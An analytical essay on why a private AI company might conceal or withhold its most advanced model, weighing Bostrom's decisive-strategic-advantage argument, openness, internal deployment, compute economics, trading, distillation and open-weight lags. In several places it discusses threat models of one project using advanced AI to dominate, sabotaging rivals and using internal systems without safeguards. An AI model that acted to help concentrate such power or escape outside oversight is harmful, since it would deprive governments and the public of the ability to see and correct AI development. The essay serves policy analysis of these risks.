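# Why a private company that builds advanced AI first might keep it secret and to itself

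## The concern and the terms it uses

A company that has trained a new artificial intelligence (AI) model must decide whom to tell about it, whom to let use it and on what terms. Usually this is a commercial decision of little consequence, because competitors have models of similar quality. It matters much more when the model is well ahead of anything public. The company then knows something about the state of the technology that governments, competitors and ordinary people do not, and it can do things that they cannot. Since at least 2011, researchers who study the long-term effects of AI have worried that whoever first builds such a system might keep it for themselves, perhaps in secret, and use their head start to gain lasting power.

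A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. The first developer is the first organisation to have a system clearly more capable than anyone else's. Much of the literature assumes that this system will be, or will soon lead to, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. Authors set the threshold for AGI differently, but most of the arguments depend only on a large gap between the first developer and everyone else. "Private" in this debate means outside government, so a publicly traded company counts as private.

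### Hiding a model and holding it back

A company can conceal that a model exists, what it can do, how the company made it, and what the company uses it for. Hiding the method is ordinary trade secrecy, and customers lose little by it. Hiding a capability can do more harm. If a company announces a model but not its skill at breaking into computer networks, the people who run those networks have no reason to prepare. If the company hides the use, outsiders know the model exists but cannot tell whether it is drafting advertisements or designing its own successor. If the company hides the model's existence, outsiders do not know to ask about any of the rest.

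Withholding means not letting outsiders use a system, whether or not they know about it. A company that announces a model and publishes its test results but refuses to sell it is withholding the model without concealing it. A company can also conceal a worrying ability in a model that it sells to anyone who pays. The difference matters for policy because requiring companies to report would end concealment but not withholding, while requiring them to sell might put a dangerous system into more hands.

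A company can use a model internally while withholding it from the public. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. Every frontier model passes through this stage, at least briefly. They expect companies to keep a growing number of their most capable systems internal, possibly for as long as the systems are in use. Their forecast rests mainly on incentives because, as they quote from the International AI Safety Report, "very little is publicly known about internal deployments".

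Monopoly, too, can take two forms. Under exclusive use, only the developer uses the system, for example to design its own drugs or trade on its own account. Under exclusive supply, other people may use the system, but only from one seller and on its terms. A drug company that depends on a single supplier may pay a high price and may lose access overnight, but it still benefits from the technology and can see for itself roughly what the model does. As Katja Grace (2014) notes in *Superintelligence 7*, part of an online reading group, an AI program could therefore be far more productive than the whole of humanity and still not give its maker dominance, if many different parties control the copies and use them for their own ends. A company can also combine the two forms by selling one model and keeping a better one for its own staff.

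Discussions of who should hold such a system focus on oversight and accountability. Oversight is the ability of outsiders to see what a project is doing and to intervene. Accountability is the duty to answer for decisions to someone who can impose consequences. Suppose the residents of a block of flats pay into a repair fund and one of them acts as treasurer. The others have oversight if they can read the bank statements and stop a payment before it goes out. The treasurer is accountable if they must explain the year's spending to a meeting that can dismiss them. The residents can have either without the other, but if they have never seen the bank statements they have little to go on when they vote, so secrecy can make accountability ineffective even where the rules provide for it.

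### How long a lead has to be

Early versions of the worry were about states. Carl Shulman (2011), then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, pointed out that a modest edge in drones or other automated weapons would not upset the balance between major powers, because a country slightly behind could still deter an attack with older weapons, including nuclear ones. He worried instead that a state might run a secret crash programme to gain a few months or years of sole access to advanced AI, and then use the AI to develop new capabilities much faster than its rivals could.

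The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its standard form in *Superintelligence* (2014), which applies it to any project, whether run by a government or a firm. Bostrom asks whether one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a superiority in technology and other resources large enough to allow complete world domination. A company could fall far short of that and still hold an important monopoly. Bostrom's answer depends on the lead and the "takeoff". The lead is the time a rival would need to reach the first developer's present capability. The takeoff is the time AI takes to go from roughly human ability to an intelligence vastly greater than that of all humanity combined.

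If the takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before the next one starts. If it lasts decades, several projects will go through it at the same time, and none will be far enough ahead to dominate. A takeoff of months or years could produce either outcome. To estimate a realistic lead, Bostrom looked at six technologies that the superpowers raced to develop in the twentieth century. The gap between the leader and the nearest follower ranged from about one month, for human spaceflight, to about 60 months, for missiles that carry several independently aimed warheads. For the atomic bomb it was 49 months. Leads of a few months to a few years therefore seem normal, and they would be decisive only if the AI takeoff took about as long or less.

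Progress may speed up during the takeoff, which complicates the comparison. Bostrom defines the rate of improvement as the design effort applied to a system divided by the system's resistance to improvement. At a point he calls the crossover, the AI itself begins to supply most of the design effort, and each improvement helps produce the next. Suppose a takeoff lasts a year, with nine months before the crossover and three after it, and one project starts six months before its nearest rival. The leader reaches the crossover in month nine and finishes in month twelve, but the rival doesn't reach the crossover until month fifteen. Although their takeoffs overlap, the leader has a finished superintelligence for three months while the rival still relies mostly on human researchers. Bostrom thinks this would be enough to disable the competition.

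A company that leads in AI has a reason for secrecy because followers can catch up more easily if they can copy its ideas. The leader can slow them down by stopping leaks or, as Bostrom suggests, by sabotaging rival projects. A follower who falls too far behind may also become unable to use what the leader knows. How long a secret would last depends on how fast the AI develops. If development took decades, the news would get out. If it took months or years, a small group might keep the secret, although Bostrom expected intelligence agencies to watch the most promising private projects if they took the prospect seriously. The host state could then nationalise a project or shut it down.

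This argument is conditional. Bostrom says that the formula is only qualitative until someone specifies how to measure intelligence and design effort, and the durations in the one-year example are assumptions. In a contribution to Grace's reading group, the researcher Paul Christiano disputed the assumption that a small group could stay ahead. He argued that new technologies usually spread because they are worth more when more people use them, so a small group normally sells or leases what it has and larger groups then overtake it. To outcompete the rest of the world, he estimated, a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity, which is conceivable but unlikely. A team with a larger budget would need a smaller jump. By the same arithmetic, a company that spends 100 billion dollars would need a hundredfold jump. Grace adds that developers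 may never face a real choice between selling the technology and keeping it to themselves, since one option will probably be obviously better in the circumstances.

The disagreement continues. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that the concern could still apply if progress is gradual, because faster progress shortens the lead a project needs. Kokotajlo later added a notice that the original argument contained a big mistake, so it is weak support for the concern. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a more recent and more confident version from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who claims that "a lead of mere months could be decisive" if AI improves explosively. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) replies that very advanced AI might well overwhelm a rival who had only today's systems, but perhaps not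 a rival whose own AI is just slightly behind. A large lead would then be necessary but hard to get, because states can steal models under current levels of security, and a country that saw itself losing might turn to sabotage or even a military strike. Both sides accept Bostrom's framework but disagree about how fast AI will improve at the most advanced levels, which nobody has yet observed.

### What openness would and would not cure

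If the danger is that a few people monopolise the technology, the obvious remedy is to share it. Bostrom's 2017 paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* examines that remedy. At the time, researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly published their latest work, and OpenAI had made openness part of its name. Unless he says otherwise, Bostrom uses "openness" to mean promptly releasing source code and freely publishing algorithms and scientific ideas.

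If this kind of openness gives everyone the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, and more of them stay close to the leader. One developer is then less likely to become powerful enough to keep the benefits of advanced AI to itself. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, gave this as a reason for the project, saying that if everybody has AI, no small set of people can have an overwhelming share of its power.

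The drawback is a tighter race. Suppose that a safety mechanism takes six months to design and test, and that the work can begin only once the rest of the system is running. A developer with a year's lead can stop to do this, but one with a month's lead will lose first place to somebody less careful. The more competitors there are near the front, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without safeguards. The same problem arises if the safe version of a system is much slower than the unsafe one. So the lead that makes a monopoly possible also gives a careful developer time to work on safety.

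Bostrom argues that openness can also make capture by a small group more likely. If computing power is plentiful and only one idea is missing, publishing everything else puts that last idea within reach of a very small team. On balance, Bostrom judges that a closer race is probably bad for human survival, partly because a world with many independent holders of advanced AI might be unable to coordinate against a weapon that is cheap to make and hard to defend against. A reader who fears a corporate or political takeover more than a failure of coordination could accept each step of this analysis and still disagree about whether a closer race is bad overall.

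Whether openness is desirable depends on what a developer is open about. Openness about source code and science creates the racing problem, but mostly near the critical stage of development. Ideas published many years earlier would have spread by then anyway, so early openness does little harm. A developer might therefore start open and close later, but a policy it can reverse doesn't credibly commit it to sharing the final product.

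Bostrom sees almost no downside to sharing safety methods, as long as doing so does not give away much else. Outsiders are especially useful here because developers can deceive themselves more easily about whether a system is safe than about whether it works, since a failure to work soon becomes obvious. Bostrom also generally welcomes openness about a project's goals and its governance, meaning who controls it. Rivals who expect to benefit from a competitor's success have less reason to cut corners to beat it, and Bostrom suggests that developers could strengthen this effect by owning shares in one another.

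Openness about capabilities has mixed effects. If people know what the best systems can do, they can plan, and governments can see when to step in. But this knowledge may also spur competitors on, and it may make nationalisation more likely because a government would know which project to take over. Publishing code, by contrast, makes nationalisation less likely because it leaves less to seize. A company that fears a state takeover therefore has its own reason to hide what its model can do, even if it is happy to publish how the model works.

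In *Clopen AI*, a commentary for the Future of Life Institute, Viktoriya Krakovna (2016) sorted these kinds of information into technical (papers, data, code) and strategic (goals, forecasts, the membership of ethics boards), and noted that Bostrom's doubts mainly concern the technical kind. Krakovna also suggested dividing the code, so that a developer could publish the part that defines the system's goals and withhold the part that makes it good at achieving them. The public could then check the goals without being able to run the system. Krakovna recognized that any such scheme has a practical weakness, because outsiders can hardly verify how much of its technical information a company is really sharing.

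### The position in December 2026

Private companies now have the most advanced AI. News coverage shows no government with a frontier project of its own, though a secret one would not appear there. US federal agencies have, however, committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, which uses AI to speed up research across 278 projects (Stan, 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*). The leading companies have stronger models than the ones they sell, and Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, gives a reason for holding some of them back that concerns safety rather than monopoly.

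## Why withholding a model could pay, and why selling it could pay more

A company might keep its best model to itself for commercial reasons as well as for safety. Stix and colleagues, who forecast a shift to internal use, give the fullest account of these commercial reasons. The most advanced systems can do the work of scarce and expensive researchers, and a company racing towards AGI gains little by giving rivals access to its best model. But AI companies earn their money by selling access to models, and they need a lot of revenue to pay for computers.

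### Faster research

An AI company's scarcest workers are the people who design and test new models. Once a model can do much of their work, the company can run as many copies as its computers allow. Stix and colleagues imagine a firm that goes from hundreds of AI researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions. The copies help build a better model, which then does more of the research. They write that revenue from selling access "may quickly pale in comparison" to what a company could gain this way. They do not estimate either amount, and their argument concerns future models, but the process has begun. Fortune (2026) reports that engineers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ship roughly eight times as much code per quarter as they did before 2025, though this does not mean that research moves eight times as fast.

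A company could use a new model for its own research and sell it to customers at the same time, because software can run in many places at once. The company has a reason to withhold the model only if rivals would use it to speed up their own research, or if the company has too few computers to serve customers and run all the experiments it wants.

A company could widen its lead by keeping a model from its rivals. Suppose, for illustration, that it leads by six months and its new model makes its research 1.5 times as fast as theirs. If it withholds the model for 12 months, it makes as much progress as its rivals would make in 18, so its lead grows from six months to 12. If it releases the model instead, and rivals get the same speed-up, both sides make 18 months' worth of progress. The gap stays at six months' worth, which the rivals could now cover in four months because they work faster.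 If they also copy what they see in the model, the gap shrinks further.

In this example, each month of withholding adds half a month to the lead. The gain depends on how fast the company works compared with its rivals, so a large speed-up adds little to the lead if everyone has one. If the rivals had unreleased models that made their own research 1.4 times as fast, withholding for a year would add only 1.2 months. This is a serious limit in practice, since several leading companies already have stronger models than the ones they sell. The example also assumes that withholding costs nothing. If lost sales forced the company to rent fewer computers, and its speed fell from 1.5 to 1.25 times that of its rivals, its lead after a year would be nine months.

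### Computing power and who pays for it

A chip can't answer a customer's question and run an experiment at the same time. This hardly matters when chips are plentiful. Stix and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $40 million to train but only a few cents per question to run, so a company with idle chips would want as many customers as it could find. When chips are scarce, the company has to give up experiments to serve customers, and that loss matters more than the few cents per question.

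Chips are scarce now. Forlini (2026) says in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic's success depends on its access to computing power. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company has had to buy some of its capacity under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than multi-year ones. Such a company has to compare what customers will pay for an hour of computing with what its researchers could do in that hour. A better model increases both, so a shortage of chips does not always favour using them for research.

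Customers also pay for most of the chips. In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic took in $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. That covered about 97% of its $17.5 billion in operating expenses. It has also committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which is more than 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. If Anthropic stopped selling and kept spending at the third-quarter rate, that money would last about two years, or less as the commitments fall due. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, worries about this mismatch because the company must pay for its computers whatever happens, while its customers can leave at any time.

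Two years might still be enough for a company that expected its research to succeed within months. These figures come from the prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing, which also gives Stix and colleagues some support. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from a close reading that the business plan centers on "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. On this reading, sales finance the research that the company considers decisive, and it might move chips from customers to research as it neared that goal. But companies use a prospectus to warn investors about almost everything that could go wrong, so it is weak evidence of what the managers would do.

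### What rivals could take from a released model

A rival that buys access to a model can use it as a research assistant, and can also distil it by training a model of its own on the answers. Stix and colleagues argue that reaching AGI first might give a company an advantage that nobody could overcome. If so, it would make sense to stop competitors from buying access to the systems that lead to AGI. Stix and colleagues also quote a comparison with wartime codebreakers, whose work was decisive because so few people understood it and could use it.

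Knowledge is hard to sell. Arrow (1962) pointed out in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* that buyers do not know what a piece of information is worth until they have it, and by then they have acquired it for nothing. A steelmaker, for example, will not pay an engineer for a way to halve its fuel bill before seeing the method, but once the engineer has explained it, the steelmaker no longer needs to pay. Even if the information is sold, the buyer can reproduce it at little or no cost and so destroy the seller's monopoly. Arrow concluded that, without legal protection, the owner can keep an effective monopoly only by using the information itself and selling it to nobody. He doubted that this would be worth much, since other people might be able to make better use of the information.

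The paradox is less severe than it looks. The steelmaker knows what halving its fuel bill would be worth, but not whether the engineer really has such a method and will hand it over. *Arrow's Paradox and Markets for Nonproprietary Information* (Leppälä, 2013) argues more generally that buyers can often judge beforehand whether information would be relevant to them, so their doubts shift to the seller's ability and reliability. A seller can reduce those doubts with a good record, or by agreeing to take payment only if the method works.

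An AI company can also get around Arrow's paradox by selling answers while keeping the model on its own computers. A customer can try the service for a week, find out what it is worth, and still have to pay for the second week. The paradox applies fully only if the company tries to sell its training methods or the model itself. But Arrow noted that any productive use of information reveals at least part of it, and distillation works because each answer reveals a little about the model that produced it. The company can refuse to serve known competitors or limit how much one account may buy, but a competitor can get answers through another customer. Withholding the model from all customers prevents this, but it doesn't stop employees from taking what they know to a new job, which Arrow also listed among the ways that information spreads.

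Withholding a model denies little to a rival that already has a similar one, and the company may lose customers to that rival. Anthropic's recent results suggest how quickly this can happen. Its quarterly revenue growth fell from about 144% in the second quarter of 2026 to about 47% in the third. Mowshowitz links the slowdown to a period when its models compared less well with those of OpenAI and others, though he says demand may also be seasonal. Lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about another $600 million. A company facing such close competition can hardly afford to keep its best model off the market for long.

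### What an announcement gives away

When a company publishes test results for a model it does not sell, rivals still learn what is possible, and they can use the news to raise money or redirect their research. Stix and colleagues suggest that companies might therefore stop sharing information about their most advanced systems, to "cool" the race while they work towards AGI in private. This is a reason to conceal a model's abilities, whereas a company that fears only distillation could withhold the model and still talk about it freely. Secrecy may not slow the race, however, because rivals who expect a competitor to hide its progress may assume it is further ahead than it is and race just as hard.

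Secrecy also makes it harder to raise money. Investors face a version of Arrow's problem because they cannot value a model they have not seen, and each demonstration means more people could leak the secret. A company with several successful products can more easily ask investors to trust its account of the next one. The start-up Safe Superintelligence asks for more trust, since it says it has one goal and one product, a safe superintelligence. Stix and colleagues infer that it would very probably keep every earlier system to itself, including any that people might regard as AGI. Its founders have shown that a company can adopt such a plan, but it is unclear how long investors would keep funding one, especially if it needed computing power on Anthropic's scale.

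Secrecy also makes recruitment harder. Researchers who cannot talk about their results build no public reputation, and fewer people apply to a company they have never heard of. This matters less as AI takes over more of the research, so secrecy might do the least harm to a company when it has the most to hide.

### Trading and other private uses

Besides improving its position in the AI industry, a company that withholds a model could use it to make money directly. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, made this argument in a short social media post quoted in gentic.news' *Wharton Professor Argues First AGI Would Be Kept Secret* (2026). He reasoned that financial markets would be the easiest place to make money fast from a superhuman AI, so the first lab to build one would almost certainly keep quiet about it for as long as it could. "Beats charging for API access," he added,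 referring to the fees software developers pay to use a model in their own programs.

Mollick gave no figures, but an older argument in economics shows how such a plan could work and what problems it faces. Eli Whitney patented the cotton gin, a machine that separates cotton fibre from its seeds, in 1794. He and his partners then tried for years, mostly without success, to stop others from copying it. In *The Private and Social Value of Information*, Hirshleifer (1971) observed that Whitney had overlooked another source of profit. Whitney was the first to know that cotton was about to become much cheaper to process, so he could have bet on the price of cotton, on land that could grow it and on the firms that would store and ship it.

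Hirshleifer worked out the gain in a simple model where people trade claims to next year's corn. A claim that pays one unit after a good harvest costs 0.3. A trader with wealth of 200 who alone knows that the harvest will be good can buy about 667 of these claims. When everyone else finds out, their price rises to 0.5 and the trader's holding is worth 333. The trader's wealth has grown by two thirds without growing any corn, at the expense of the people who sold the claims.

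The trader in this model profits when the news comes out, and so has a strong incentive to publicise it after buying. Mollick expects the lab to stay silent, but the incentive depends on what the company is betting on. If it bets that its new model will ruin certain software firms, it gains when investors learn about the model, so it has a reason to delay the announcement only until it has placed its bets. Trading gives it a reason for long concealment only if it uses the model to find mispriced shares day after day, because it then gains for as long as nobody else can do the same.

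Both kinds have limits, most of which Hirshleifer identified. A trader can bet only what they own or can borrow, and will struggle to sell a share in the secret to someone richer. Other events may also spoil the bet. Whitney could not be sure which way the price of cotton would go, because many things besides his machine affected it. Hirshleifer's example also assumes that one person's purchases barely move the price, which would not be true of a company trading tens of billions of dollars.

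Anthropic's accounts show that to replace its third-quarter revenue by trading, it would have had to earn about 12% in three months on all of its $146.6 billion, part of which is a line of credit. It would have needed somewhat less than this because it would have saved the cost of serving customers, but it would have been risking the money for its data centres. Mollick's argument is more convincing for a small laboratory that makes a sudden breakthrough, since it has few sales to give up, although it would also have less money to trade with.

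Instead of trading, a company could enter its customers' industries. It could use the model to design drugs, then sell them and keep the whole profit rather than collect a fee. Arrow's doubt about owners who use their own inventions applies here, because a drug company already has laboratories, experience with clinical trials and a sales force, which an AI company would have to build or buy. A general-purpose model is also useful in thousands of industries, and no company can enter them all at once. Customers in other industries might leave a supplier that seemed likely to compete with them next. These objections would weaken if a model could run most of a new business itself, but even then the company would have to wait for factories to be built and trials to finish.

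### Regulation, seizure and misuse

A company that fears nationalisation has a reason to hide what its model can do, as Bostrom's analysis of openness implies. It may also fear regulation, since governments would come under pressure to restrict a model that could replace a large part of the workforce or break into secure networks. Secrecy postpones both, and the company might want the time to strengthen its position, or might simply want to avoid rules it considers foolish.

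Officials who discover a concealed model, though, have more reason for alarm than if the company had announced it, and the company will have lost the credibility it needs to argue for lenient treatment. Stix and colleagues suggest that a company could also give governments information about its internal systems in exchange for access to energy and better protection against theft, both of which would help it stay ahead. General warnings of danger do not seem to frighten off investors, either. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic tells prospective shareholders its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors might respond very differently to evidence that a particular model could do something terrible next month.

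A company can also withhold a model because it fears what customers would do with it. Suppose a model can find serious flaws in widely used software. If the company sells it at once, criminals can exploit the flaws before the software's maintainers have had a chance to repair them. This is a good reason to delay a release, but the delay also benefits the company by keeping the model away from rivals and freeing computers for research. The managers may sincerely believe in the danger and also welcome the commercial advantage, and they may not know which of the two decided the matter.

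Outsiders can learn more about a company's motives from how it withholds a model than from the fact that it does. A company concerned mainly about misuse would probably give access to people who can build defences, state in advance what would have to change before a release, and restrict its own staff's use. Stix and colleagues note that a company has weaker incentives to make a model safe for internal use than for sale, because its reputation with customers is not at stake. An internal version may lack the safeguards of a public one, and an employee could misuse it. A company that refuses to sell a model on safety grounds but lets its own researchers use it without limits reduces the risk of misuse by customers but leaves other risks, including misuse by staff.

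A company also learns about a model by releasing it. Models on sale generally go through more rounds of testing, and a wide range of users then find faults and uses that the developer had not thought of. Without this, Stix and colleagues warn, a company may discover a security problem in an internal system only after something has gone wrong. Withholding a model also hurts the company commercially, because complaints from paying customers show which tasks the model still does badly. The company could get some of this feedback by giving the model to a few hundred trusted outsiders. It would learn less than from a general release, but it would keep the model away from most competitors.

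### Selling the previous model

Most of the arguments for selling show only that a company needs to sell some model, so it can sell an older one and keep the newest for itself. Sales of the older model still pay for computers and give investors figures to look at, and its users still send in complaints. Rivals can distil only the older model. The company loses the extra money it would have earned by selling the new one.

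Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the new model would bring in $20 billion a quarter and the old one still brings in $17 billion. Withholding the new model then costs $3 billion a quarter, less whatever the company saves on computing. If a rival releases something better than the old model, many customers will switch. If revenue from the old model fell to $10 billion, the cost of withholding would rise to $10 billion a quarter.

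A company can therefore withhold its newest model cheaply as long as the one it sells is still among the best available. This favours a company with a long lead, which could keep its customers by releasing each model just before a rival matched the previous one, while its own staff always had something better. Even with a long lead, though, withholding could be expensive if the new model is far better than anything else on sale, because the company would give up the enormous price customers might pay for it.

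### When withholding wins

The two invented examples give a rough test of whether withholding pays. Withholding the new model for a year adds six months to the company's lead and, at $3 billion a quarter, costs $12 billion. That pays if the company values each extra month of lead at more than $2 billion. Suppose instead that rivals have strong internal models, so a year of withholding adds only 1.2 months, and that one of them has released a better product, which raises the cost of withholding to $40 billion. Each extra month would then have to be worth more than $33 billion, about Anthropic's revenue over six months. Gains from trading, or from experiments on the computers that customers would have used, would lower these thresholds. The loss of user feedback would raise them.

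Withholding a model is therefore most attractive to a company when the model greatly speeds up research, rivals have nothing similar, and the company's older model still sells well. The company must also be able to pay its bills while it withholds the model. With commitments like Anthropic's, that requires either continued sales or investors who will accept years of heavy spending based on a promise. Concealing the model is harder, because investors, employees and perhaps officials must all either not know about it or keep it secret.

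Much then depends on what a month of lead is worth, which managers will judge as much by their beliefs as by their accounts. If they think the first company to automate its research will win everything, they may value a month at far more than $33 billion and withhold the model even at a heavy loss. If they expect rivals to catch up within weeks, by copying or through their own research, they will do better to sell the model while they can still charge a high price.

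## Whether a head start can grow into a monopoly

How much a one-month lead helps depends on how much the leader's system improves in that month and on whether rivals can catch up. If an ability doubles every d months and a rival follows the leader's path L months behind, the leader has 2^(L/d) times as much of that ability as the rival. A six-month lead therefore gives the leader about 1.4 times as much if the ability doubles every 12 months, and four times as much if it doubles every three months.

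If both companies keep doubling their AI's capability every three months, a rival that is six months behind stays six months and a factor of four behind. The leader's advantage grows only if its lead in time lengthens or progress speeds up.

### How much capability six months buys

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how efficiently AI models choose experiments on eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting training data and adapting existing models. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same in every run, wrote and ran the programs. Each attempt was limited to 40 hours on a single high-end chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same limits, and each model was compared with the best human attempt on each problem. A model counted as twice as efficient if it needed 20 hours to reach a score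 that took the expert 40.

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, a company three months ahead of a rival would have models twice as efficient, and a company six months ahead would have models four times as efficient. Before December 2025 the doubling time was 14 months, so a six-month lead made models only about 1.35 times as efficient. A company that kept the same lead in months throughout would therefore have pulled much further ahead on this measure. Kokotajlo's argument that faster progress shortens the lead a project needs relies on this effect. The estimate is rough, because the doubling time could plausibly be anything from 1.7 to 5 months, and a six-month lead would then make models between 2.3 and 11.5 times as efficient.

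Even an exact figure would not measure a company's overall power. Jaffe and Sherburn also compared the final results models reached after the full 40 hours, and by that measure performance doubled only every 14.6 months. A model six months newer therefore needs about a quarter of the computing time to match an earlier result, but with equal time its final result is only about a third better. Every attempt also received an unusually quick and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four problems, the two models they tested became roughly half as efficient, though with so few problems the drop could be chance. They checked 540 submissions for originality and found no component that was new to the research literature.

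TasteVal does not test whether a model can decide which problems are worth working on. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 research proposals by AI agents with the papers that human researchers later published in the same areas. The agents' ideas matched those papers only 18% as well as human researchers' ideas did. This measures agreement with other researchers, so an excellent idea that nobody else had would count as a miss. The agents mainly struggled to turn the directions a field was working on into the specific approaches that researchers later pursued, and had less trouble finding the directions themselves.

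Experiments are also only part of research. If they take up half of a project's time, making them four times as efficient makes the whole project 1.6 times as fast. Turning better research into market share or political influence takes further steps, and the lead may shrink at each one.

### What would widen the lead

The usual argument for a growing lead is that AI will improve AI. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps to find better algorithms, but the easy improvements run out. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), the process sustains itself if a 1% improvement in the algorithms speeds up the discovery of further improvements by more than 1%, with no extra staff or computing power. Growth then accelerates, whereas below that threshold it slows unless the company keeps adding people and chips.

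The threshold also matters for competition. Suppose two companies have equal resources, but one has algorithms rated at 100 and the other at 80. If growth slows as algorithms improve, the leader might grow by 20% while the follower grows by 25%, which cuts the leader's advantage from 1.25 times to 1.2. If growth accelerates, the leader might grow by 30% and the follower by 25%, which raises the advantage to 1.3. In both cases the follower reaches each level the same number of months after the leader, but that delay leaves it proportionally further behind when growth accelerates.

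Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI research is still below the threshold. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, the research group Epoch AI's combined score for AI models. Each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by about 15% for the process to sustain itself, but they estimate that each point has raised it by only around 9% since coding agents arrived. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation based on reports of how much AI helps engineers, and they think the gain per point has been rising.

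TasteVal adds a route that the 9% leaves out, because a model that chooses better experiments gets more from the same chips. Jaffe and Sherburn calculate that their trend would make progress self-sustaining under most of Cunningham and colleagues' assumptions, but only in a fully automated laboratory. If a third of the research budget still went to human researchers, progress would be self-sustaining under only the more optimistic half of the assumptions, and under none of them if experiments took more than about 30% of the budget. When they put their trend into a published forecasting model, the probability that better research judgement alone would set off accelerating progress rose from 51% to 88%. They call these results naive extrapolations, because the results are valid only if what holds for tidy problems on one chip also holds for full-scale research.

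An acceleration could also be brief, a pattern Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose training a model has two steps that each cost $50 million, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting the cost of that step tenfold reduces the total from $100 million to $55 million, and even eliminating it would only halve the total. Once the leader has used up the easy gains, it is limited by the step AI cannot improve, while its rivals make the same gains a few months later.

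Revenue can lengthen the lead. A company with the best product earns more, so it buys more chips and runs more experiments than its rivals. Cunningham and colleagues think this loop already operates inside AI companies. But a leader has to spend heavily just to keep its share of the supply, because the amount of new AI computing capacity doubles every nine months (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Outside investors also pay for much of the laboratories' spending, so a company that is behind but has wealthy backers can buy chips too. Withholding the best model from sale protects the research lead but reduces the revenue available for chips and experiments.

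### Followers who skip the early steps

A rival does not have to repeat everything the leader did. Suppose a company uses one model to help build a second, and the second to help build a third, and sells access to the third. A rival that buys access can use it to help build a fourth, without having paid for the first two. This rival is a fast follower, a company that catches up cheaply by copying or using what the leader has made. If the argument is right, using models to build better ones gives the leader less of an advantage than it seems to, because anyone who can use the latest model benefits from all the work behind it. The leader can forbid customers to use its model to develop competing ones, but it would have trouble detecting a breach, because an engineer who asks for help with a training program looks much like any other programmer.

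The leader can, however, keep its best model for its own research and sell weaker models, specialised ones or finished products. The follower then has to build on whatever the leader has released. If the leader keeps each new model to itself for four months, and a follower needs three months to match a model once it is on sale, the leader stays seven months ahead. This lead is a factor of 5 in experimental efficiency at TasteVal's three-month doubling time, but a factor of only 1.4 at the slower rate for final results.

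This reply works only if the follower depends on the leader. A thief who copies a model's weights, the trained numbers that determine how it behaves, gets the unreleased system. Employees who change jobs take methods with them, including some the company has never used in a product. And a rival with an equally good model doesn't need the leader's. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on Epoch's index in late October 2026. Less than three weeks later, Bogaart and colleagues reported a new record by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. If either company had withheld its model that autumn, the other would still have had one about as good.

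Distillation is harder to assess because companies that do it have reason not to say so. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) writes in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that American companies and security agencies stepped up their efforts against distillation in the autumn of 2026. Many people expected Chinese models to fall behind. But in October the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came close to the best American models. 佘 takes this as evidence that Chinese developers do not depend on copying. The evidence is weak because Moonshot could have collected American models' answers before the restrictions or found ways around them, but it does suggest that blocking distillation will not be enough to preserve a lead.

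### How far behind the followers are

Open-weight models give the best public measure of how quickly others catch up. Anyone can download and run one, so they are available even to people whom the leading companies refuse to serve. For each important open-weight model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored as high. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap depends on when models are released. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and the other 29 days are the time that had passed since.

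Other measurements give similar or somewhat longer gaps. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found an average gap of four months on Epoch's index for the first part of 2026. Closed models seem to be further ahead at breaking into computer systems. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reported in October 2026 that the best open-weight model for this purpose, GLM-5.3, matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, put the gap at four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

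In tests by CAISI, the American government's testing centre, the gap was by contrast smaller for cyber skills than for general ability. CAISI rated the earlier GLM-5.2 as similar overall to a closed model from December 2025, but similar in cyber skills to one from February 2026. The results evidently depend on which tasks the testers choose, and a difference of a month or two between studies means little.

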